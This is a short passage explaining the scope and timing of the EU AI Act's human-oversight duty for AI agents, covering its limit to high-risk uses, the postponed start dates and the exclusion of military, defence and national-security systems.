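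The rule also covers only high-risk uses. Agents that order spare parts would probably not count, so the supply agency could run all 200 without appointing anyone. The rule does not apply yet, either. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in force since July moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

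The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company runs them. A European army that buys agents to plan its supply convoys therefore has no duty under the Act to give them a trained supervisor, and would have to write that duty into its own rules or its contract. A system built for an army does come under the Act if a police force later uses it for ordinary policing.
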